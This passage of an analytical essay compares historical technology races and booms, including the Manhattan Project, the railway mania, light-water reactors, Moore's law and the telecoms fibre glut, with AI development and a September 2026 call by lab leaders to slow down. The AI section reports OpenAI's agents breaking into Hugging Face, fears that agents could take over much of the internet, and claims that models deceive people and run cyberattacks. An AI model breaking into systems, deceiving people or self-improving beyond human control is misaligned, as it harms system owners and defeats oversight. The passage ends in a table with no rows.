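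Politics explains why governments provided the funding, but Gwern better explains why it didn't produce thinking machines. His argument partly supports determinism, because it implies that even a rich and committed government can't build a technology before its prerequisites exist. But it doesn't imply that the technology must arrive as soon as those prerequisites are in place.

### Which links held

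| Race | Fear of a rival brought money | Talent strengthened the project | Oversight was lenient | Where the loop failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes, and hardly anyone left | Yes, because of secrecy | Nowhere before the bomb was ready |
| Missile gap | Yes | Little evidence | Critics mostly wanted more missiles | Satellites disproved the fear, but the build-up continued |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes | Jobs became an argument for continuing | Yes, at the FAA | Congress cut off the money |
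| 1980s computing | Yes | Yes, especially in universities | Yes, in competition law | Researchers could not deliver the promised AI |

Fear of a rival brought money to each of these projects, but evidence that the rival was less of a threat had much less effect on spending. The Manhattan Project continued without a German bomb to deter, and Nixon kept funding the SST after his own panel played down the foreign threat. By then each project had supporters with other reasons to continue, such as jobs, scientific curiosity or a different enemy. If AI follows the same pattern, proof that China is not racing to superintelligence would weaken one argument for speed but might not slow the American labs.

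American officials overestimated the rival in all four cases, but they have also underestimated rivals, so a government can't safely assume that its rivals are weak. In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

Of the four projects, opponents stopped only the SST. Almost all its money came from one source, so a few votes in Congress could end it. Opponents of AI lack that advantage because frontier labs have many investors and millions of paying customers. No single vote could cut off the labs' funding, although a law could still restrict what they build. Most private companies were sceptical of DARPA's plans in the 1980s, whereas today private companies are themselves paying for the data centres.

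### Collections of abandoned technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people could have pursued but didn't, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case qualifies only if someone could have expected substantial gains from a technology but held back because of harm to others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count.

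AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
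| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards risk blame for harm but get little credit for speed |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, particularly when regulators enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early on. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate researchers until the editor of a major journal discussed it publicly. Within two years, the number of papers on it had increased more than twentyfold, which suggests that norms that depend on a small community can disappear quickly.

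The group acknowledges that the main weakness is that it is unclear who could have collected the gains, and that the real incentive might have been $10 billion rather than $1 trillion. Cooling the planet would benefit nearly everyone, so a country that paid for it would get only a fraction of the value. A vaccine maker couldn't charge for all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved, but an AI company can charge its customers directly. The three cases are also weak evidence about races because none involves a rival who would gain a military advantage.

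In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the academic site Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas looks at a wider range of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. He lists about 160 candidates, from an early Soviet version of the internet to a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

His evidence most relevant to AI concerns nuclear weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 programmes, and ten countries have built the bomb, which implies that around 70% of the programmes stopped short. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as a technology that spread despite efforts to stop it, but they leave out the larger number of governments that gave up. However, some of these governments could rely on an American promise to defend them, and nobody has offered countries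 a comparable substitute for superintelligence.

A broad definition of restraint also includes doubtful cases. Maas counts DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but it is a poor example because it ran for ten years and failed to build the machines it promised. He suggests that electric cars lost to petrol partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries could explain much of the decline. Maas acknowledges that many of the cases need much more investigation, and warns that some common reasons for restraint are weaker in AI, which can earn money at every stage of development and has no single owner who could shut it down.

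### Races that left no records

People are much more likely to remember a race that produced a bomb or put a satellite in orbit than a proposal that an official rejected after one meeting. If they do remember the proposal, they may assume it would never have worked. Suppose 20 of 100 rivalries over new technology become full races and the other 80 fade away. If historians write about 90% of the races but only 10% of the rivalries that faded, their books will describe 18 races and 8 faded rivalries. A reader would conclude that about 69% of rivalries become races, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but a bias of this kind could make racing seem close to inevitable.

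The collections have the opposite bias. AI Impacts finds its cases partly by brainstorming and asking people for examples of restraint, and Maas also looks for paths that people did not take. A list of 160 possible cases shows that restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead.

AI has the same problem today. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that researchers mostly study AI systems already in use and know little about the decisions that come before. If a frontier lab quietly decided not to train a dangerous model, outsiders might never find out.

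A fairer count would start with everything people proposed at a certain time, just as the studies Clancy collected start with whole populations of papers or patents. Historians could list every technology in which witnesses told Congress in 1963 that a foreign rival might get ahead, then find out how many the United States built, how many it dropped, and whether the rival ever built them.

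## Commercial booms: railways, nuclear reactors, microchips and telecoms

A government can keep funding a project that never earns anything, but private investors eventually want a return. Booms led by investors or companies therefore resemble AI more than the atomic bomb or the missile build-up do. Railways, nuclear reactors and telecoms all disappointed the people who paid for them, mainly because demand grew more slowly than they expected. Microchips, by contrast, kept improving for half a century.

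### The railway mania

In the 1840s, British investors paid for a national railway network almost entirely out of their own savings. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) describes this in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* as by many measures the greatest technology mania in history. In 1847, the peak year, investors spent about £44 million on railways, compared with a total national government budget of about £50 million. According to Odlyzko, the labourers building the lines that year outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

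The railway mania of the 1840s followed a smaller one in the 1830s, which had also looked reckless but ended up making money for investors, as Odlyzko (2010) describes in *This time is different*. Some of the older lines paid excellent dividends. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one of them, which had cost £50 each, paid 10% for some years and at one time rose to £120. Anyone who had listened to the critics in the 1830s had missed a good investment, so people were less inclined to listen in the 1840s.

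High share prices attracted promoters, who announced new lines and sold shares in them. The promoters hired engineers to estimate the cost and "traffic takers" to forecast revenue from the traffic already on nearby roads and canals. They also bought advertising, and by the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen railway periodicals, two of them daily. Even the most reputable, the *Railway Record*, printed a promoter's own text as if its staff had written it. This became public because the editor sued over an unpaid bill of £12.50 (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*).

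A railway company also needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell. Parliament's committees routinely accepted estimates that left out unavoidable costs, even though they questioned witnesses for weeks and newspaper reports gave the impression that they checked everything. In 1845 one engineer admitted that his estimate of about £6.4 million left out carriages and other equipment, which would add over £1 million, and hardly anyone took notice. Low estimates made it easier to sell shares, and Parliament's approval made the estimates look trustworthy.

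The British government was lenient toward railway expansion even though it had no foreign rival to keep up with. Many leading politicians, including Peel, Gladstone and Disraeli, had money in railways, either directly or through close relatives. Peel, the prime minister, made only mild attempts to limit the expansion.

| Year | Miles Parliament approved | Miles in service | Annual revenue per mile |
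|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before construction spending did. Companies needed about a year after approval to start work and several more to finish. Even in 1850, with shares near their lowest point, they spent more than in any year before 1845, because completing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for nothing. Construction spending was therefore a poor guide to investors' confidence for years, and spending on AI data centres could become one too.

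### Why the railway boom ended

Building so many lines at once made labour and materials more expensive, probably by 15–25%. This balancing effect did not ruin investors by itself. The larger problem was too little traffic on the new lines. Railways earned £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko calculates that investors' plans implied railways would earn about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of the economy, but they earned £15 million in 1852.

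The East Anglian Railway told Parliament that its lines would cost £8,786 a mile and bring in annual revenue of £1,070 a mile. They cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855 they brought in £687 a mile. If profit was the same share of revenue as the company had planned, its return was about 2.4% instead of the promised 7.7%.

Accounting practices hid the disappointment for a while. Companies counted profits from every open mile, but shareholders in a new branch usually received no dividends until the whole branch opened. Suppose a company had 100 miles of old line and had opened 150 of 200 new miles, with 100 of those 150 on unfinished branches. It would count the profits from 250 miles but pay dividends only on the capital behind 150. If every mile cost and earned the same, dividends would look two-thirds higher than they should have been. Expansion could therefore support share prices and help companies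 raise money for more expansion.

In 1849 investigators exposed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the railway industry, for falsifying accounts and stealing from shareholders. Odlyzko thinks the public blamed fraud partly to avoid reflecting on its own mistakes. An index of railway shares had fallen by 64% since 1845, and Brontë's shares were down to £20.

Odlyzko argues that anyone could have predicted the crash with ordinary arithmetic. That is a little harsh, since the traffic takers' forecasts had been remarkably accurate in the 1830s. But investors also had many explicit warnings from *The Times*, *The Economist* and others. The most influential critics misunderstood the danger, and Odlyzko suspects that their warnings encouraged people to invest. Warnings that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful may also encourage some investors.

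The railways themselves survived. Mileage roughly tripled during the boom, and by the early 1920s Britain had about 24,000 miles of line, as many as enthusiasts in 1845 had imagined for 1850. One empty Scottish valley, which readers took to be the setting of a satire on absurd railway schemes, had two railways by 1894. The network was inefficient, although Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced a worse one. Investors also regained confidence. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another mania that added about as much mileage again, helped by opaque accounts and looser regulation.

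The enthusiasts correctly predicted that railways would transform the country, but they misjudged the timing by half a century, which mattered more for their savings.

### How one reactor design won

Most nuclear power stations cool their reactors with ordinary water, which engineers call "light" to distinguish it from heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, while Britain and France started with gas-cooled ones, which at first seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) explains light water's eventual dominance as a case of lock-in, in which an early lead grows, as in Arthur's model.

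The lead came from the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and put its first one to sea in 1955. The American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to show that it led in peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Adapting a naval design was the fastest way to get one, and the resulting station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

Public support then widened the lead. The US government paid for research and subsidised early light-water plants at home and in Europe. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay. Manufacturers had been unwilling to build without such a limit, because private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage.

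In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price that made nuclear power look competitive with coal. Under such a *turnkey* contract, the builder hands over a finished plant and pays for any cost overrun. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants this way and, by later estimates, lost up to $1 billion on them. They hoped to recover the losses once experience had made reactors cheaper to build.

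Nuclear reactor manufacturers told buyers their prices but kept the true costs secret. Electricity companies ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and they kept ordering after the manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices. Each order seemed to confirm that the others had been sensible. Hardly anyone had yet operated a large reactor, so cost forecasts came mostly from people inside the industry and rested on very little data.

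By the time other designs were ready, light-water reactors had more trained engineers, suppliers and operating experience behind them. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, despite years of national investment.

Cowan writes that experts considered light-water reactors inferior. Gas-cooled reactors run hotter and turn more of their heat into electricity, and heavy-water reactors can use natural uranium. But no other design received as much development, so the comparison is partly guesswork. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors also went badly. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. The Navy's influence on the choice of design is much clearer than any resulting harm.

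### The cancelled reactors

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year. American companies ordered roughly 250 reactors and cancelled about half of them, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. They then ordered none for about thirty years.

One reason was that demand for electricity began to grow more slowly. Americans' use of it had grown by about 7% a year, but after the oil crisis of 1973 the growth fell to between 2% and 3%. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at 7% but rises by only 28% at 2.5%, so a company that had planned for the faster rate could cancel most of its new plants. Construction also took longer and cost far more than expected, just as interest rates were rising. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two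 reactors it had abandoned.

Many of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so fear of accidents can't have started the decline, though stricter safety rules added to the cost. The government's attitude had also changed by then. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

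*History of Technology Policy* (1995) treats the rise and fall of American nuclear power as a case of industrial policy, in which a government protects favoured industries to help them compete internationally. This help gave the industry an early lead and many orders, but it could not increase demand for electricity.

Lock-in decided which reactor the remaining buyers chose, but not how many they bought. AI could develop similarly, with one approach beating all the others while the industry grows much more slowly than its investors expect. The spread of nuclear power also depended on more than the technology. While American companies were cancelling light-water reactors, France's state-owned utility built more than 50 of them, which came to generate about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

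### A forecast that became a timetable

Moore's law, the best-known example of a self-fulfilling expectation in technology, began as a short-term forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the cost of making a chip hardly depended on how many components it held. Adding components therefore made each component cheaper, until defects spoiled too many chips. Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least in each year, drew a line through five points and found that the number was doubling annually. He predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate.

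In 1975 Moore changed the rate to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*). According to Mollick (2006), such revisions partly explain why Moore's law looks so reliable. Moore had expected the old rate to last a few more years because of a new kind of memory chip, but natural radiation disturbed the chips and the slowdown came almost at once. He also left most chips from 1965–1968 off his graph because they fell short of what manufacturers could have made. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977, and it appeared to show nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.

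Moore recalled that in 1975 nobody seemed to be planning a business around his forecast, so the first decade of rapid progress in microchips can't have depended on people believing it.

That changed as the industry grew. In the late 1970s manufacturers settled on a few standard processes and products, which made it easier for foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, to enter. A company that fell behind now lost customers quickly. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. The 1984 change in competition law made it easier for American chipmakers to cooperate. In 1987 they formed a consortium, Sematech, to compete with Japanese firms, and the government paid part of its cost.

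In the early 1990s American chipmakers wrote a shared roadmap, a plan of what each part of the industry would have to achieve and by when. They later made it international. The plan helps because chipmakers can't use a machine that prints finer lines until the coatings and inspection tools that go with it are ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip needs ten suppliers and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all ten are ready is only 35%. If a common timetable raises each supplier's chance to 98%, the combined chance rises to 82%. Each supplier also has more reason to invest if it expects the other nine to be ready.

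The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to one that Congress might pass, because leading companies in effect agreed to keep it (IEEE Spectrum, *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*). Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore used the law to sell Intel's chips and beat its competitors. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the right equipment, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law and helped set up the roadmaps.

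### What physics and customers allowed

Kevin Kelly, who also regards the general sequence of discoveries as inevitable, takes the opposite view from Brock. He thinks the law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

Silicon was unusual because, for decades, shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and faster without making the chip run much hotter. No roadmap could have made cars or aeroplanes improve at that rate. Expectations also could not overcome silicon's physical limits. Around 2005, processors' clock speeds levelled off because the chips were overheating, even though Intel had been planning much faster ones.

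Customers were just as important. Mollick describes the demand for memory chips as almost bottomless, with many buyers upgrading at each new generation. If buyers had been content with their old chips, the roadmap would have led the industry to build factories it didn't need. A paper in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) warns that citing Moore's law as an explanation can hide more than it reveals, and that the law has no clear economic consequences without further assumptions.

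Gordon Moore said his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted by van Gerven in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* goes further. It says that nothing about the law was inevitable, and credits engineers' work and market incentives as well as silicon.

The roadmap probably affected timing most. It could help suppliers take a technically feasible step together a year or two sooner, but it could not remove technical limits. Nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without it, because there was no second chip industry without a roadmap to compare. AI companies have no comparable joint plan, but their shared belief that larger models will perform better may similarly persuade chipmakers and power companies to build ahead of demand.

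### False claims about internet traffic

In the late 1990s, people in the telecoms industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every 100 days. This had been true in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web and American traffic grew about a hundredfold. Traffic then went back to roughly doubling every year, and Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, considers even that rate unprecedented.

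The difference becomes enormous within a few years. The middle column gives rough estimates of traffic on the main American networks each December, and the last shows what traffic would have been if it had really doubled every 100 days from 1996.

| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
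| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Officials repeated the popular claim, though by the end of 2000 it implied at least a thousand times more traffic than there was. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, that the US Commerce Department published the claim in April 1998 as an estimate by UUNET, a large internet provider owned by WorldCom. Reed Hundt, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic was still doubling every 90 days in 1999.

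UUNET's executives had usually been more careful than the people who quoted them. Odlyzko (2010) notes in a follow-up message that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, they were talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the internet as a whole. A company can double its capacity whether or not anyone uses it, but if outsiders mistake capacity for demand, its construction gives other companies a reason to build.

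Few people checked claims about how fast internet traffic was growing. In March 2000 the chairman of London's main internet exchange said its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days. The best American figures were not public. Investors in AI are somewhat better informed because Anthropic's filings now report its revenue, but they still have to guess how fast that revenue will grow.

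### The fibre glut

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave many more companies the chance to act on the claims. It let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets, and made the established local companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Congress wanted to increase competition at home, not to protect American firms from foreign ones. New companies borrowed heavily, and the industry spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. In Europe, telephone companies spent a similar amount on licences for mobile internet services, so governments there made money directly from investors' optimism.

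In a boom, a company that forecasts demand accurately may still fail if its rivals act on a false forecast. Global Crossing, which laid a cable under the Atlantic, was more realistic than most. It correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but it also assumed, wrongly, that competitors would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed. Competitors who believed the much higher growth rates raised the money and built anyway, and their extra capacity pushed prices down. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after admitting to a huge accounting fraud.

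*Technobubbles* compares WorldCom's fraud with Hudson's. In both booms, the public paid most attention to the criminals, although overestimates of demand did more damage.

By one estimate, only 2.7% of the fibre was in use in 2002. That figure overstates the waste, because digging is the expensive part and a company that has opened a trench has good reason to lay more fibre than it needs. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through a single strand, so each fibre could carry far more than its builders had planned.

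Much of the unused fibre probably never carried any traffic, because better fibre became available. The empty conduits buried alongside it were more useful. Carriers often laid four conduits and filled only one, and years later some pulled new fibre through the others. Cheap capacity probably also helped later services such as online video, though the people who had paid for it rarely shared in the profits. The boom also drew in young workers, whose pay later fell behind, as the French employment records show.

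### The eight cases together

The table adds the four government-led races. The first four columns show whether expectations brought money, whether talent followed, whether progress was visible and whether governments were lenient. The loop closed if the results of one round helped bring in money for the next. Several entries are judgements that another historian might dispute.

| Case | Money | Talent | Progress | Lenient rules | Did the loop close? | What broke it | What remained |
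|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Yes | Yes | Yes, but little profit | Yes, without a foreign rival | For two or three years | Low revenue | A national network |
| US nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | At first | Yes, partly because of rivalry | Until about 1974 | High costs and slower growth in demand | About 100 reactors and one main design |
| Microchips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, because of Japan | Yes, mostly without government | Nothing, though heat slowed it | Cheap computing |
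| Telecoms, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slower than claimed | Yes, without a foreign rival | For about four years | Debt and unsold capacity | Conduits and some fibre |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Secrecy took their place | It did not need to | Nothing before 1945 | Nuclear arsenals |
| Missile gap | Yes | Little evidence | Yes | Little evidence | Perhaps, through Soviet reactions | Nothing, as spending outlasted the fear | About 1,000 American missiles |
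| Supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, at the FAA | No | Congress | A ban on sonic booms over land |
| 1980s computing | Yes | Yes | Less than promised | Yes, in competition law | No | Missed goals | Trained engineers |

Expectations attracted investment in every case, and talent usually followed. Governments responded much less consistently. Parliament in the 1840s and Congress in 1996 both made expansion easier, though neither had a foreign competitor to worry about, which is another reason to doubt that AI's development depends on American fear of China.

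Unlike the other commercial booms, each round of investment in chips gave customers a cheaper or better product, and they responded by wanting more. New railways and fibre networks mostly added capacity faster than people wanted to use it. If AI resembles chips, the loop could last for decades. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that it might, but railway revenue per mile was also still rising in 1845, during the railway mania.

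A crash in AI might also leave less behind than the railway and telecoms crashes did. Railway embankments and buried conduits stayed useful for decades, whereas most of the money in a data centre goes on equipment that wears out much sooner. The buildings, power lines and published research would last longer.

Eight cases are too few to support a general rule, and they are not independent. American rivalry with the Soviet Union influenced at least four of them, and the railway boom of the 1840s grew out of an earlier one. All eight are also famous, so the sample favours booms that became very large before they ended.

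None of the four commercial booms ended because a government decided to stop it, but this is weak evidence that governments can't stop one. If governments had ended a third of all such booms, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that four picked at random included none of those.

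## The call by AI company leaders to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival frontier labs said within nine hours of one another that AI should develop more slowly. If a self-reinforcing loop drives AI's development, they are among the people best placed to weaken it, so the twelve weeks that followed are a test of its strength. The test is imperfect because investors, researchers and governments all heard the news at once.

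### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei of Anthropic began the call to slow down with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which he asks companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors. This is called *recursive self-improvement*, and it could become too fast for people to understand and control. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

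Amodei was also alarmed by the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He told other companies to act as if the attack had happened to them, and admitted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

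He thinks the pause that experts requested in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

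His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | Who was committed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Each frontier lab | Anthropic |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Labs and governments in democratic countries | Nobody |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments and check that they comply | The United States, its allies and China | Nobody |

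The only binding step is to put evaluators inside labs. This does not slow development by itself, but it could matter a great deal because the evaluators can tell whether a lab has really stopped a training run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to stop when they can quickly see that a rival has stopped. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less.

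He also argued that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them.

### Nine hours of agreement

Berkowitz (2026) gives the order of events in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab that makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In these messages, none of the leaders named anything their own company would delay.

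Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In an interview released the same day as the essay, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

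The company leaders were all under pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

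A slower race also suited some of them commercially. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Its revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, which disappointed some shareholders, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Weak growth is a good reason to postpone a share sale. Anthropic was ahead and was preparing a share sale of its own.

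Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role for that reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all led by the company that is winning.

Self-interest doesn't show that the statements were insincere, though a few words posted online are weak evidence that any lab would actually slow down.

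### Huang and other critics

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was the most prominent executive to disagree. Three days after the essay, he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). He told CBS News that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*) and that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. A few weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026).

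Huang mainly argues that people don't have to choose between fast innovation and safety. That is true of some safety work, such as fixing security holes, which engineers can do while a model trains. But it doesn't refute Amodei's claim that researchers need time to understand each model before AI builds a stronger one. Huang also has a financial interest, because frontier labs buy more of Nvidia's chips when they are in a hurry. On 24 September he called fears about human extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

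David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let less careful adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. The challenge was fair because outsiders could later check whether the companies had slowed down.

### The market on 14 September

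Share trading resumed on the Monday after the essay. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports these changes from that morning:

| Mainly sell chips | Change | Mainly buy chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% | Alphabet | Up almost 2% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Down 5–6% | Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
| Index of chip companies | Down almost 6% | Meta | Up about 1.4% |
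| | | Amazon | Down about 1.6% |

The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 1% that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*.

The analyst Gil Luria explained the split by saying that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure much more than those that buy it. If progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centres and collect the revenue from those they already had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash.

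The contest model predicts this. In the earlier example with two companies, joint restraint doubles their profits but cuts their suppliers' sales from $60 billion to $20 billion. A competition regulator might therefore be suspicious of such an agreement, even if its purpose was safety.

Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun. No lab had announced a moratorium on training, he said, and until all of them did, "they're not actually slowing down". Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending was in no danger, because Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. That would help explain why Meta's shares rose, but not why chipmakers' shares fell.

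Other news also affected prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the central bank to raise rates that week. These events could easily have pushed down technology shares even without the essay. They explain the rise in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta much less well, so the split between chip buyers and chip sellers is better evidence about the call's effect than the overall fall. Even so, expensive chip shares may be more sensitive to interest rates than shares in companies with several profitable businesses.

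In the following weeks, the hyperscalers did not do what Luria had predicted, and their spending plans were still growing in October. If investors bought these shares hoping for lower spending, they have been wrong so far. The leaders' call moved share prices within a day, but there is no sign that it reduced investment.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the call almost at once. On 14 September, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put him on speakerphone before an audience in Los Angeles, and Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax". He said the push to slow down might come from political opponents or China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) adds that Trump called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and criticised states that refused permits for them.

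Two weeks later Trump brought the companies together at the White House. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the meeting Huang questioned Amodei about his warnings and led a push to rename AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

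Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps on outside evaluators similar to his own. But it did not limit the rate of progress, which was the part of his plan for which he most needed a government.

The leaders of four frontier labs asked for restraint and the president resisted, which complicates the usual account of regulatory deference. Trump's mention of China fits a fear of foreign rivals, and his enthusiasm for data centres fits a wish for economic growth. Nvidia did want speed, so lobbying may also have played a part. It seems unlikely, though, that Washington stayed lenient only because the labs demanded it.

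China's labs showed no sign of joining in. Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, and the Chinese lab Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the weekend of the essay. Chinese companies had little reason to respond to a plan whose author wanted to preserve the American lead and keep restricting their chip supply. Their leaders' silence is also weak evidence about the Chinese government, which promised in November to speed up AI legislation.

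The two governments did make some progress. In the same month that Trump suspected a Chinese plot, his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, but neither government could use it to check whether the other has paused a training run, and Amodei's third step would need that kind of check.

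### What the labs slowed

The companies' own statements show several delays:

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
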